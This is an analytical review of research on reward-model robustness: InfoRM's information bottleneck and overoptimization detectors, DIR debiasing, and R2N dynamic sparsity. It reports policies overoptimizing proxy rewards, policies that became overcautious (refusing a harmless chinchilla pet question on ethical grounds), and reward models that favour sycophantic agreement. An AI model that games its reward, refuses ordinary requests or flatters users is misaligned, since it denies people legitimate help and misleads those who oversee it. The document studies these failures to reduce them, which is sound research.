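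This procedure selects a width for good behavior during policy training, but the narrow layer was meant to address a somewhat different problem, the fitting of label noise. A developer could find the width at which a reward model starts fitting label noise by measuring its loss on held-out preference pairs, without training a policy. Overoptimization can occur even with perfectly accurate labels, so a wide bottleneck may fail the check for reasons unrelated to contradictory preferences.

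Outside simulations, there is no gold model to reveal overoptimization, but Miao and colleagues noticed that many overoptimized responses lay far from the others in InfoRM's bottleneck. They had GPT-4 identify overoptimized responses by looking for excessive caution, departures from what the user wanted, and long, meaningless repetition. Sometimes the outliers were a group of responses that separated from the rest of the policy's output, and sometimes the whole output moved away from where it had been before policy training.

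Their Integrated Cluster Deviation Score (ICDS) adds the two kinds of movement together:

1. Generate responses with the policy from before reinforcement learning and the policy from after it, and compute their bottleneck representations. Group each set with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and does not need the number of clusters in advance. Use a density threshold to identify the main clusters.
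2. Within the trained policy's responses, measure how far the smaller clusters lie from the main one, and weight each distance by the number of responses in the cluster.
3. Measure the distance between the largest cluster before training and the largest cluster after it.
4. Add the results of steps 2 and 3.

In the paper's test with a standard reward model, ICDS rose by about 500 percent between steps 1,000 and 1,200 of policy training and then stayed high. A jump like that is a plausible warning, but the level of the score is harder to interpret because step 3 counts every shift in the policy's output, including shifts that come from learning to write better answers.

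Miao and colleagues used the outliers to choose InfoRM's width. At this stage, width meant the number of vectors in the representation, each containing 128 numbers. Outliers became more pronounced as the width rose from 3 to 9, 16 and 25, so they chose 3 (384 numbers in total), with $\beta = 0.0001$. In the conference version, width means the length of a single vector. There they list candidate widths of 32, 64 and 128 and candidate $\beta$ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and report the best results with a width of 128 and $\beta = 0.1$.

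### From ICDS to the Cluster Separation Index

The conference version replaced ICDS with the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), which has a simpler definition. DBSCAN now groups only the trained policy's responses into clusters $C_1, \ldots, C_n$. For each cluster, the procedure averages the representations to find the center $c_i$, and then finds the distance $d_i$ from that center to the nearest response of the original policy. The index is

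$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i|\, d_i,$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of responses in the cluster.

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 responses form a cluster whose center is 0.1 from the nearest original response, and that the other 50 form a cluster at a distance of 4. The large cluster contributes 95 and the small one 200, for a total of 295. If all 1,000 responses had been in the large cluster, with its center still at 0.1, the total would have been 100.

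CSI allows the policy to move toward any region where the original policy produced even one response. ICDS would count the same movement if it changed the position of the largest cluster. CSI is therefore less likely to penalize improvement, but it could also miss a policy that starts repeating a bad answer the original gave occasionally.

DBSCAN leaves isolated points outside every cluster, and the pseudocode for CSI appears to treat all of them as one more cluster. If these outliers lie on opposite sides of the main group, their average could fall near its middle, and they would add little to the index. CSI should therefore work best when overoptimized responses resemble each other, as repetitive or overcautious ones often do.

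Miao and colleagues also built an early-stopping rule on CSI. At each evaluation, it divides the latest change in the index by the average of the earlier changes and ends policy training if the ratio exceeds 10, a threshold they chose empirically. Because the rule relies on a sudden jump, it doesn't require deciding what level of CSI is acceptable. However, it requires generating and encoding a set of test responses at every evaluation, and the researchers acknowledge that detection is somewhat delayed.

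Comparing CSI between different bottlenecks is less reliable. Miao and colleagues found lower CSI at the best-performing width and $\beta$ than at other settings, and concluded that the index can help developers choose both. But a larger $\beta$ pulls every representation toward zero, which shortens the distances between them, so CSI could fall even if the policy's responses were no better.

In the journal version, Miao and colleagues address this problem of scale by measuring each response's Mahalanobis distance from the original policy's responses, which accounts for how widely those responses spread in each direction. If the original representations follow a normal distribution, the squared distance has a known distribution, so they can flag a response when a distance at least that large would occur less than 1 percent of the time by chance. The new index, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability,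 is the proportion of flagged responses. An unchanged policy should score about 1 percent at any width or $\beta$ if the normal approximation is good.

### What width and β limit

Adding a dimension to the bottleneck does not force the model to use it. The encoder can give the new dimension a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every text, which adds nothing to the penalty, and $g$ can learn to ignore it. A model with width 128 can therefore behave like one with width 32. Width only limits how many dimensions the model can use, while $\beta$ sets how strongly the information in them is penalized.

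With $\beta = 0.1$ and 128 dimensions available, $\beta$ is likely to restrict the model long before width does. A reward model can always score every response equally, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats per pair and no penalty. The best solution can't have a higher total loss than this, so its penalty can't exceed 0.69. Dividing by $\beta$ gives a limit of 6.9 nats per pair, or about 3.5 per response. A dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 uses 0.82 nats, so a response could use roughly four such dimensions.

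With $\beta = 0.0001$, the same calculation allows almost 3,500 nats per response, or about 9 nats for each of the 384 numbers in the first version's bottleneck, so the penalty hardly restricts anything. Both calculations assume that the code sums the penalty over all dimensions, as the formula does. If the two versions of the code scaled the penalty differently, that might explain part of the thousandfold change in $\beta$.

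Width is also a poor measure of how much information can pass through the bottleneck. Without noise, a single real number could encode an entire response in its decimal places. Sampling noise prevents this by making nearby values hard to distinguish. If the noise in one dimension has standard deviation $\tau$, and the means vary between texts so that the values overall follow a standard normal distribution, the dimension carries exactly $\ln(1/\tau)$ nats. This is 0.69 nats for $\tau = 0.5$ and 4.6 nats for $\tau = 0.01$, so one dimension with the smaller noise can carry more information than six with the larger noise.

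The penalty discourages precision but does not prevent it. A lower limit on $\tau$ would make width a firmer constraint on complexity. *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and Tao, 2022) used such a limit in an earlier bottleneck model for estimating camera motion. Its minimum of 0.1 would allow at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, per dimension under the same assumption about the spread of values. The InfoRM papers describe no equivalent limit.

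### Memorized labels can pass through one dimension

InfoRM has slightly more parameters than a standard reward model. The language model in front of the bottleneck keeps all its parameters, and training can change them. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, so at a width of 128, the layer that produces the means and standard deviations has about 1 million weights, compared with 4,096 for the scalar head of a standard reward model. Reducing the width to 32 would remove roughly 800,000 of those weights but none of the billions in the language model.

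This matters for label noise because a memorized label takes very little information to encode. Suppose the language model has memorized which response won each training comparison, including the ones that annotators got wrong. It can encode this in a single dimension by giving winners a mean of 1 and losers a mean of −1, both with standard deviation 0.5. If $g$ multiplies the sampled value by 2.5, winners score 5 points higher than losers on average, and the expected loss on the training labels is about 0.03 nats even with the sampling noise.

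The two responses together use 1.64 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ this adds 0.16 to the loss, for a total of 0.19. A model that learned only the shared preference would have a loss of at least 0.56 if a quarter of the labels contradicted it, as in the earlier example. Memorizing every label therefore gives a much lower InfoRM training loss than learning only the shared preference, and a one-dimensional bottleneck is wide enough to memorize them.

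Increasing $\beta$ would not solve this. The penalty depends on how much information passes through the bottleneck, regardless of whether it reflects a real preference or a memorized mistake. Representing the shared preference lowers the loss by at most 0.13 nats per pair, while memorizing labels lowers it by about 0.66. As $\beta$ increased, the penalty would therefore outweigh the benefit of representing the shared preference before it outweighed the benefit of memorizing labels.

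The noise keeps score gaps finite, because a very large multiplier in $g$ would turn an occasional unlucky draw into a huge loss. However, a quarter of the gaps would still have the wrong sign.

InfoRM does not necessarily memorize its training labels in practice. To reach the solution above, the language model would have to learn thousands of individual exceptions, and Miao and colleagues trained their reward models for only a single pass to prevent overfitting. Any resistance to bad labels may therefore come partly from early stopping.

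The bottleneck is more likely to filter out distracting features. If the language model computes the length, topic and tone of a response, sending all of them to $g$ incurs a larger penalty than sending only the ones that improve predictions, so the encoder tends to learn to drop the others. This fits the explanation in the later versions of the paper better than the original argument about contradictory labels. However, the encoder will still keep a feature that predicts the labels well, whether or not people care about it.

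### The generalization bound

In the first version of InfoRM, Miao and colleagues also argue from theory that controlling width protects the reward model from inconsistent data. They write that model complexity has been proven to limit the expected generalization error of bottleneck methods. The proof they cite is in the paper on camera motion by Zhang and colleagues, whose model predicts how a camera has moved between two images.

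Its main theorem concerns the difference between the loss on new data, $R(\Theta)$, and the average loss on the training data, $R_T(\Theta)$, where $\Theta$ stands for the learned parameters:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\Theta) - R_T(\Theta)\big] \le a^{L/2}\sqrt{\frac{2c^2}{n}\,I(X;S)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $c$ describes how widely the loss varies. $L$ is the number of layers that lose information, and $a$ is a constant below 1. The theorem limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data, but not the loss itself, so a model that learned nothing could satisfy it easily. It also assumes that the training data and new data come from the same distribution of inputs, so it does not cover the new responses that arise during policy training.

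The proof builds on earlier work that limits the same difference by $I(X;\Theta)$, the information that the learned parameters contain about the training data. This is a natural measure of memorization. To replace it with $I(X;S)$, Zhang and colleagues assume that the prediction is a one-to-one function of the input and the parameters, so that different inputs never lead to the same prediction. Their lemma then states that

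$$I(X;S) \ge I(X;\Theta) + H(X \mid \Theta).$$

The right side equals $H(X)$, the total uncertainty about the input, by the definition of mutual information. The representation cannot contain more information about the input than that, so $I(X;S)$ must equal $H(X)$. Under the assumption, the bottleneck must therefore preserve everything about the input, and no choice of $\beta$ or width can make the bound smaller. The assumption also conflicts with the purpose of a reward model, which should give equally good responses the same score. Zhang and colleagues concede that the assumption may be conservative and leave a looser version to future research.

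The main theorem does not mention width, but two corollaries come closer. One replaces $I(X;S)$ with $\log|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of distinct values the representation can take. For real-valued representations that number is infinite at every width, so the bound is useless without rounding. The other corollary assumes that each of the $d$ dimensions lies between $-M$ and $M$ and that a fine grid can approximate the values. It gives the bound

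$$a^{L/2}\, c\,\sqrt{\frac{d\log d + 2d\log(2M) + d\log n}{n}}.$$

This bound does cover width, and implies that $d$ should grow no faster than $n/\log n$. InfoRM's normal distributions have no maximum value, but restricting them to between −3 and 3 would be a reasonable approximation if they stay close to the standard normal. With 20,000 preference pairs, losses between 0 and 5 nats (so $c$ is 2.5), and the unknown factor $a^{L/2}$ left out, the bound is about 0.86 nats at width 128 and 0.41 at width 32, compared with a loss of 0.69 from guessing. The factor could make both numbers smaller, but without an estimate of it, the bound is little help in choosing a width.

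The conference version of InfoRM repeats the theorem with $\log I(X;S)$ in place of $I(X;S)$. This is probably a slip, because the logarithm is negative whenever the representation contains less than 1 nat, and the square root then has no real value. Miao and colleagues also describe the result as a bound on the dimensionality of the representation, although their formula contains the number of distinct values, $|S|$.

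Zhang and colleagues found some experimental support for a link between width and sample size. They trained their model on portions of one driving video and tested it on two others with slower driving. A width of 384 worked well with a quarter of the data, so the $n/\log n$ rule predicted widths of about 684 for half the data and 1,232 for all of it. Of the five widths they tried, from 256 to 2,048, the best were 512 and 1,024, respectively. The best width increased with the amount of data, but the tested widths were too far apart to establish the exact rate. The labels were calibrated measurements of camera motion, so the experiment did not test whether a narrower bottleneck helps a model ignore contradictory labels.

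## What the InfoRM experiments show about complexity

The claim that a narrow bottleneck protects a reward model from bad labels depends on experiments, because neither InfoRM's training objective nor the generalization bound establishes it. Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with standard reward models in simulations and on human preference data, and InfoRM usually did better, often by a wide margin. But nearly all of these comparisons introduce the narrow layer, the information penalty and the sampling noise together. Only a few runs vary the width, and their results conflict on whether a narrower layer is better.

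### Simulations with reversed labels

The simulations follow the gold and proxy design of Gao and colleagues, with the reversed labels that Coste and colleagues added. Miao and colleagues built the proxies on language models from the Pythia family with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model was built on Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. The policy, another 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, wrote two responses to each of 20,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold model labeled the better one. For the noisy version of the data, the researchers reversed 25 percent of the labels. They trained each proxy for a single pass over the data, then trained the policy on another 20,000 instructions with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

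With the 1.4-billion-parameter standard proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, and label noise made the problem much worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising with or without label noise. In the first version of the paper, Miao and colleagues reported that InfoRM improved the gold score by about 50 percent without noise and 40 percent with it.

The two percentages suggest that the bottleneck's advantage shrank slightly when a quarter of the labels were wrong. It should have grown if the bottleneck helped mainly by keeping out bad labels. However, the percentages are hard to interpret because the gold score has no natural zero. Adding 10 points to every score would change both percentages without changing which responses are better. The different shapes of the curves are better evidence. Noise destabilized the standard model but not InfoRM, so something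 in InfoRM probably limits the damage from reversed labels, though the experiment doesn't show which part.

The researchers also trained policies on prompts from Flan, a collection of language tasks that differ from the AlpacaFarm instructions. With InfoRM, the final gold score was about 7 percent lower than on AlpacaFarm, compared with drops of about 20 and 25 percent for the two baselines. All these reward models had been trained on the noisy data, so the comparison measures how well they work on unfamiliar prompts at one level of noise. A reward model that relied less on features peculiar to AlpacaFarm could show the same smaller drop even if wrong labels affected it just as much.

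InfoRM's advantage doesn't seem to come only from giving smaller scores, which would push the policy less hard. Smaller scores were also a possible explanation for the benefit of Zhu and colleagues' smoothed labels. In the conference version, Miao and colleagues came close to testing this by training policies against the standard proxy with a range of KL penalties, again with 25 percent label noise. Doubling the penalty's weight has the same effect on the best policy as halving every score, so if only scale mattered, some penalty in the range should match InfoRM. InfoRM did better at every weight they tried. Increasing the weight at first made training more stable, but above 0.001 the final gold score suffered.

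### Larger proxies and label noise

In the InfoRM simulations, Miao and colleagues trained proxies of all three sizes on the same noisy data, and the policies trained with InfoRM reached higher gold scores as the proxy grew. The largest proxy has twenty times as many parameters as the smallest, so it has far more room to store 5,000 wrong labels. If excess capacity makes a reward model fit bad labels, the smaller proxies should have had an advantage on this data.

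The bottleneck might have kept the larger models from using their extra capacity to overfit. But the researchers say that enlarging a standard reward model also helps, though less than adding the bottleneck, and they call the two improvements complementary. A larger Pythia model also starts with a better understanding of language, which may outweigh any extra tendency to memorize, especially in a single pass over the data. So these results do not isolate the effect of capacity either. They do show that restricting what passes through the bottleneck can help without shrinking the network in front of it.

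### Experiments with human preference data

For the experiments on human preferences, Miao and colleagues started both the policy and the reward models from a 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, and separately on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Because they had no gold model, they used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies' responses. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, to reduce any bias toward the response shown first.

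The conference version compares InfoRM with four alternatives, two of which use several reward models. The ensemble averages its members' scores and subtracts a penalty when they disagree, while weight averaging merges the parameters of separately trained reward models into one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost, leaving out ties.

| Opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
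|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| Weight averaging | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison, although its lead over weight averaging on AlpacaFarm was only about one percentage point. Ensembles and weight averaging combine separately trained models so that their different mistakes partly cancel, without reducing the capacity of the individual models. InfoRM seems to add something else, because an ensemble of InfoRM models beat the ordinary ensemble on Anthropic-Helpful by 48.7 percent to 15.6 percent. Combining InfoRM with weight averaging gave a similar result.

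The size of InfoRM's lead depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the baselines. They trained policies against the standard reward model at three learning rates, and InfoRM's win rate against these policies on Anthropic-Helpful ranged from 54.5 to 64.1 percent. The table uses the settings at which the baselines did best. In the first version of the paper, InfoRM beat the standard model on AlpacaFarm by 66.7 percent to 11.1, a much wider margin than the 45.1 to 23.5 above. Better tuning of the baseline may explain part of the change, but the researchers also switched to a newer Vicuna model and chose different bottleneck settings. They also acknowledge that GPT-4's judgments vary with the wording of its prompt.

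### What isolates the effect of width

A direct test of complexity modulation would involve training models with bottlenecks of several widths on clean and noisy labels, with β held fixed. If a narrow layer keeps the model from fitting bad labels, the best width should shrink as the noise increases. Neither the first version nor the conference version describes such a test, but both compare several widths and values of β in their appendices.

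| | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Widths, in numbers per response | 384, 1,152, 2,048, 3,200 | 32, 64, 128 |
| Best width | 384, the narrowest | 128, the widest |
| Best β | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Measure | Gold score in simulation | GPT-4 win rate on Anthropic-Harmless |

In the first version's sweep, the narrowest bottleneck gave the highest gold score, which, taken alone, supports the original argument. But Miao and colleagues do not specify whether the training labels in this sweep contained the added errors. Even if the labels did, overoptimization also occurs with perfect labels, so the narrow bottleneck may have helped for another reason.

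In the conference version, by contrast, the widest bottleneck did best, though its 128 numbers are only a third of the 384 in the first version's "narrow" bottleneck. One speculative way to reconcile the two sweeps is that the best width lies somewhere between 64 and 1,152, with narrower and wider layers both doing worse. That would fit the usual tradeoff between too little capacity and too much, but the sweeps used different models and measures of success, and their values of β differed a thousandfold. Each best width was also at the edge of its tested range, so a width outside that range might have done better still.

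In the conference version, 0.1 was also the largest candidate β, so the best InfoRM model had the largest width but the tightest limit on information. If restricting complexity helped here, it probably did so through β, which at 0.1 leaves room for only about four informative dimensions per response. Models with widths of 32 and 128 should then behave similarly, and the difference between them may be largely chance variation between training runs.

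Two further comparisons, which the papers do not describe, would help separate the effects of InfoRM's parts. One is a narrow layer with β set to zero. The other is a model that adds sampling noise to its representation without penalizing information. Adding noise during training can reduce overfitting by itself, because the network cannot rely on very precise values. The papers' main results are evidence for the bottleneck as a whole but give little guidance about its width.

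### Where prediction improves

The accuracy of the reward models is some indirect evidence of how InfoRM works. If InfoRM makes a model fit fewer bad labels, the model should predict new preference pairs better, including pairs from the same source as its training data. If InfoRM makes a model stop relying on distracting features, accuracy on same-source pairs may not improve, because a feature such as length can predict them as well as it predicted the training pairs.

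In the journal version, Miao and colleagues compare standard and InfoRM reward models built on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. On held-out pairs from the two Anthropic datasets, InfoRM was more accurate in four of the eight comparisons and less accurate in the other four. Its average gain was about 0.3 percentage points, almost all of it from Llama 3 on the harmless data. On four benchmarks from other sources, InfoRM was more accurate in all sixteen comparisons, by an average of 2 points.

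The removal of distracting features explains this pattern better than resistance to bad labels does. The evidence is not decisive, because all of these models scored between 70 and 75 percent on the Anthropic pairs, which may be close to the highest score possible with noisy held-out labels. Also, if the researchers again trained for a single pass, the standard models may have memorized few bad labels anyway.

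The conference version includes more direct evidence about length. On a dozen datasets, policies trained with InfoRM gave considerably shorter responses than policies trained with the standard reward model. The researchers also found that InfoRM reduced excessive caution, a problem they attribute to the many harmful prompts in the training data. In one example, a user asks about keeping a chinchilla as a pet. The policy trained with the standard reward model refuses on ethical grounds and repeatedly urges the user to seek support, while the InfoRM policy describes the animal's diet and habits. Such examples are hand-picked, but a learned link between refusal and reward explains them more easily than thousands of individually memorized mistakes would.

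### A change of explanation

When Miao and colleagues changed their account of the main problem from contradictory labels to distracting features, they also reinterpreted their results. In the first version, they took InfoRM's stability with 25 percent label noise as evidence that it is robust to inconsistent preference data. In the conference version, they took a similar result as evidence that it can extract relevant information from noisy data. They attributed the standard model's poor performance in the GPT-4 comparisons first to "incorrect training samples" and later to "spurious features", and in both versions they also cited shifts in the policy's responses.

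The newer explanation has more support, mainly from the accuracy and length results. But length cannot explain InfoRM's stability under simulated label noise in the same way. If the reversed labels were a random quarter of the data, as the design suggests, no feature such as length would predict which labels were wrong. Lower effective complexity is a plausible explanation for the stability in that experiment.

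The journal version also qualifies the claim that InfoRM prevents overoptimization. In the conference version's dialogue experiments, the policy trained on about two helpful prompts for every harmless one. The journal version reprints those results, including the 54.5 percent to 12.0 percent win on Anthropic-Helpful, and describes the setting as having a low risk of overoptimization. Its main experiments use equal numbers of helpful and harmless prompts, because Miao and colleagues had found that harmless prompts lead to overoptimization more often. With this mix, policies trained with InfoRM still got worse on harmless prompts late in training.

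To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty to policy training. It subtracts from each response's reward an amount proportional to the response's Mahalanobis distance from the original policy's responses in the bottleneck:

$$r(x) - \gamma\, D_M(x),$$

where $D_M$ is the distance and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The next table gives InfoRM's wins and losses against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, again in percent and without ties. The last column adds the distance penalty to InfoRM.

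| Language model | Helpful prompts | Harmless prompts | Harmless prompts, with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

With two of the four language models, InfoRM alone lost more often than it won on harmless prompts against a standard reward model with a KL penalty. The standard model has no bottleneck, and the KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. Compressing the reward model's representation was therefore not a reliable substitute for limiting how far the policy could move. The distance penalty reversed both losses, but it restrains the policy and does not simplify the reward model. These experiments again compare complete methods rather than bottlenecks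 of different widths.

### Removing named features instead of compressing everything

If distracting features are the main problem, general compression may be an indirect way to remove them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, argue that InfoRM cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias because its objective does not target one. Their alternative, Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward Models (DIR), keeps the representation at full width and penalizes only the information it contains about a feature the developer has named.

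For length, DIR works as follows. A small classifier looks at the difference between the hidden states of the two responses in a pair and tries to predict whether the preferred one is longer. The reward model learns to predict the preference while making the classifier's task harder. Its loss for a batch of $B$ pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid h_i)\Big],$$

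where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the standard reward-model loss, $h_i$ is the difference between the hidden states, $b_i$ records whether the preferred response is longer, and $q$ is the classifier's predicted probability. The bracket is large when the classifier predicts a pair's own length label better than the length labels of other pairs in the batch. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the reward model pays for this. The classifier keeps learning as the hidden states change. (The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since minimizing it would then make length easier to predict.)

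On a benchmark of reward models, DIR modestly reduced the correlation between answer length and score, from 0.533 for a standard model to 0.468. Some correlation is reasonable if longer answers are sometimes better, but what remains suggests that targeting a feature does not guarantee its removal.

Li and colleagues, a different research group, also tested InfoRM. They trained policies against several reward models and measured accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, the policy trained with InfoRM averaged 62.80 percent, compared with 66.20 for DIR and 62.83 for a baseline they label "Base" without defining it. InfoRM also fell slightly below this baseline with a second starting policy. These results are much weaker than those from the GPT-4 comparisons, although the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and skills that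 training on preferences may hardly change. DIR's lead comes largely from the trivia test TriviaQA, where it scored 55.86 percent and the baseline 32.64. Without that test, the averages for the Llama policy would be about 67.5 percent for DIR, 66.8 for InfoRM and 66.6 for the baseline.

InfoRM did better in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." into 20, 40 or 80 percent of the pairs in a preference dataset. They put the phrase in the preferred response in 30, 50 or 70 percent of the altered pairs and in the rejected response in the rest. They tested the reward models on unaltered pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. InfoRM's overall accuracy was 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than the standard model's across all nine combinations of these percentages, and DIR beat InfoRM in eight of them.

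The three combinations at 50 percent are the most informative about complexity. In these, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so it gave the reward model no reason to favor agreement. InfoRM still led the standard model by 1.7 to 4.2 points. On unaltered pairs, it was more accurate in seven of the nine combinations and tied in the other two. Removing a misleading phrase cannot easily explain these gains, but a general reduction in overfitting might. On the Anthropic data, by contrast, InfoRM had almost no advantage on held-out pairs from the same source. Li and colleagues did not reverse any labels. They compared complete reward models, so the gains could come from the information penalty, the sampling noise or the narrow layer.

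## R2N: removing and adding connections during training

R2N, short for "Robust-to-Noise", deletes most of the weights in the reward model's first layer and keeps changing which ones remain during training, a technique known as dynamic sparse training. InfoRM, by contrast, restricts what passes through one narrow layer and leaves the network in front of that layer at full size. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) introduced R2N for simulated robots, whose reward models have tens of thousands of weights rather than billions.

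These reward models score robot behavior rather than text. At each time step, the network receives numbers that describe the robot's state, such as joint angles and speeds, along with the robot's action, and outputs a score. The scores over a 50-step segment add up to its total. A teacher compares two segments, and training fits the totals to the teacher's choices with the Bradley–Terry loss.

### One update, step by step

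R2N changes the training of the reward model as follows:

1. Before training, delete 80 percent of the connections between the input features and the first hidden layer, chosen at random.
2. Train the remaining weights for 100 gradient steps.
3. Remove the 20 percent of the remaining input connections whose weights are closest to zero.
4. Add the same number of connections in empty positions, choosing those where the gradient of the loss is largest in absolute value.
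5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

The rule in step 4 comes from RigL, an earlier method for training sparse networks. A missing connection acts like a weight of zero, and its gradient measures how fast the loss would change if that weight moved away from zero.

A layer with five inputs and five hidden units has 25 possible connections, and 5 of them remain at 80 percent sparsity. In this example, two inputs, speed and tilt, are relevant, and the other three, A, B and C, are random numbers. The table shows the five active connections and the two empty positions with the largest gradients.

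| Connection | Weight | Gradient | Result of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed to unit 1 | 0.62 | | Stays |
| Tilt to unit 5 | −0.40 | | Stays |
| A to unit 4 | 0.21 | | Stays |
| Speed to unit 3 | −0.17 | | Stays |
| B to unit 2 | 0.03 | | Removed |
| Speed to unit 2 | None | −0.15 | Added |
| C to unit 1 | None | 0.11 | Remains empty |

Twenty percent of five connections is one, so R2N removes the connection from B and adds one from speed. If the new weight starts at zero, the scores do not change immediately. The weight then has 100 gradient steps to grow before the next removal. A relevant input tends to push its weight in the same direction in every batch. A random input that had a large gradient by chance usually does not, so its weight stays small and R2N is likely to remove it. This filter is imperfect, since the connection from A survived the round above.

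R2N also sparsifies the input layers of the actor network, which chooses actions, and the critic network, which predicts future reward. Muslimani and colleagues list RigL for these networks too in the full paper's settings, but in their three-page conference version they describe using SET, an older method that adds connections in random positions.

The later layers keep all their connections. In a typical task, with 171 state features and four hidden layers of 128 units, removing 80 percent of the input connections eliminates only about a quarter of the reward model's weights. R2N therefore restricts which inputs the network can use much more than it restricts what the network can compute from them.

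### Performance with irrelevant features

Muslimani and colleagues tested R2N on five simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which the highest possible return is 1,000. They added features drawn at random from a standard normal distribution to each robot's state. A simulated teacher compared segments by their true reward. They mainly compared R2N with PEBBLE, a widely used method for learning from preferences that trains ordinary dense networks. Each return in the table is an average over 14 runs.

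| Task | Irrelevant features | Preference labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with R2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 90% | 400 | 660 | 717 |
| Walker-walk | 90% | 4,000 | 341 | 455 |
| Cheetah-run | 90% | 1,000 | 238 | 405 |
| Quadruped-walk | 70% | 4,000 | 185 | 309 |
| Humanoid-stand | 70% | 10,000 | 6 | 128 |

The researchers also added R2N to SURF and RUNE, two extensions of PEBBLE. SURF lets the reward model label extra segments, and RUNE uses the model's uncertainty to guide exploration. Across all 15 combinations of method and task, R2N significantly improved the final return (p ≤ 0.006) and the area under the learning curve (p ≤ 0.021), which measures how quickly the policy learns. The humanoid still hardly learned to stand.

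The benefit of R2N depends on how many features are irrelevant. In Cheetah-run with 1,000 labels, R2N raised the average return from 109 to 280 when 95 percent of the features were random, and from 474 to 598 when 70 percent were. At 20 percent, the two methods did not differ significantly. With no irrelevant features, R2N did worse, at 710 compared with 765. Muslimani and colleagues tested only whether R2N was better and report p = 0.975, so a test of whether it was worse would have given p = 0.025.

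More labels did not help the dense networks much. When 90 percent of the features were irrelevant, PEBBLE reached 277 with 10,000 labels, while R2N reached 373 with only 100.

### How much comes from changing the connections

To test whether continually changing the connections matters, Muslimani and colleagues also trained networks that kept their initial random connections. These networks had the same 80 percent sparsity in the reward model, actor and critic. The comparison used five runs per task.

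| Task | Fixed connections | R2N | p, final return | p, learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 738 | 730 | 0.620 | 0.411 |
| Walker-walk | 368 | 435 | 0.162 | 0.261 |
| Cheetah-run | 377 | 385 | 0.361 | 0.018 |
| Quadruped-walk | 284 | 356 | 0.210 | 0.463 |
| Humanoid-stand | 81 | 155 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

R2N significantly outperformed fixed connections in only two tasks, and in one of them, Cheetah-run, only in speed of learning. In Cheetah-run, fixed sparsity accounts for about 95 percent of R2N's improvement in final return over PEBBLE. This is surprising for a method meant to find the relevant features, because random deletion treats all features alike. It suggests that having fewer input weights helps by itself, which gives some support for limiting capacity.

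The support applies less clearly to the reward model, because the policy's networks were sparse too. In another Cheetah-run experiment, the researchers tested R2N separately on the reward model and on the policy's networks, the actor and critic. PEBBLE scored 238 without R2N, 265 with R2N only in the reward model, 327 with it only in the actor and critic, and 385 with it in all three. The 27-point gain from a sparse reward model alone is smaller than its standard error of about 33 points. When the policy's networks were already sparse, making the reward model sparse helped significantly, adding about 57 points. Perhaps a policy that still reacts to random inputs benefits little from a better reward.

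This ablation also allows a fairer comparison with two other methods. L1 regularization penalizes the absolute size of weights, and DropConnect temporarily disables random weights during training. They scored 240 and 219 in Cheetah-run, far below R2N's 385, but the researchers applied them only to the reward model. R2N scored 265 when it was also applied only to the reward model.

### Distracting features and wrong labels

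The "noise" in R2N's name means distracting features. Muslimani and colleagues mention uncertain or indecisive teachers but put them "outside the scope of this work", and their simulated teacher made no mistakes. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence that R2N protects a reward model from wrong labels.

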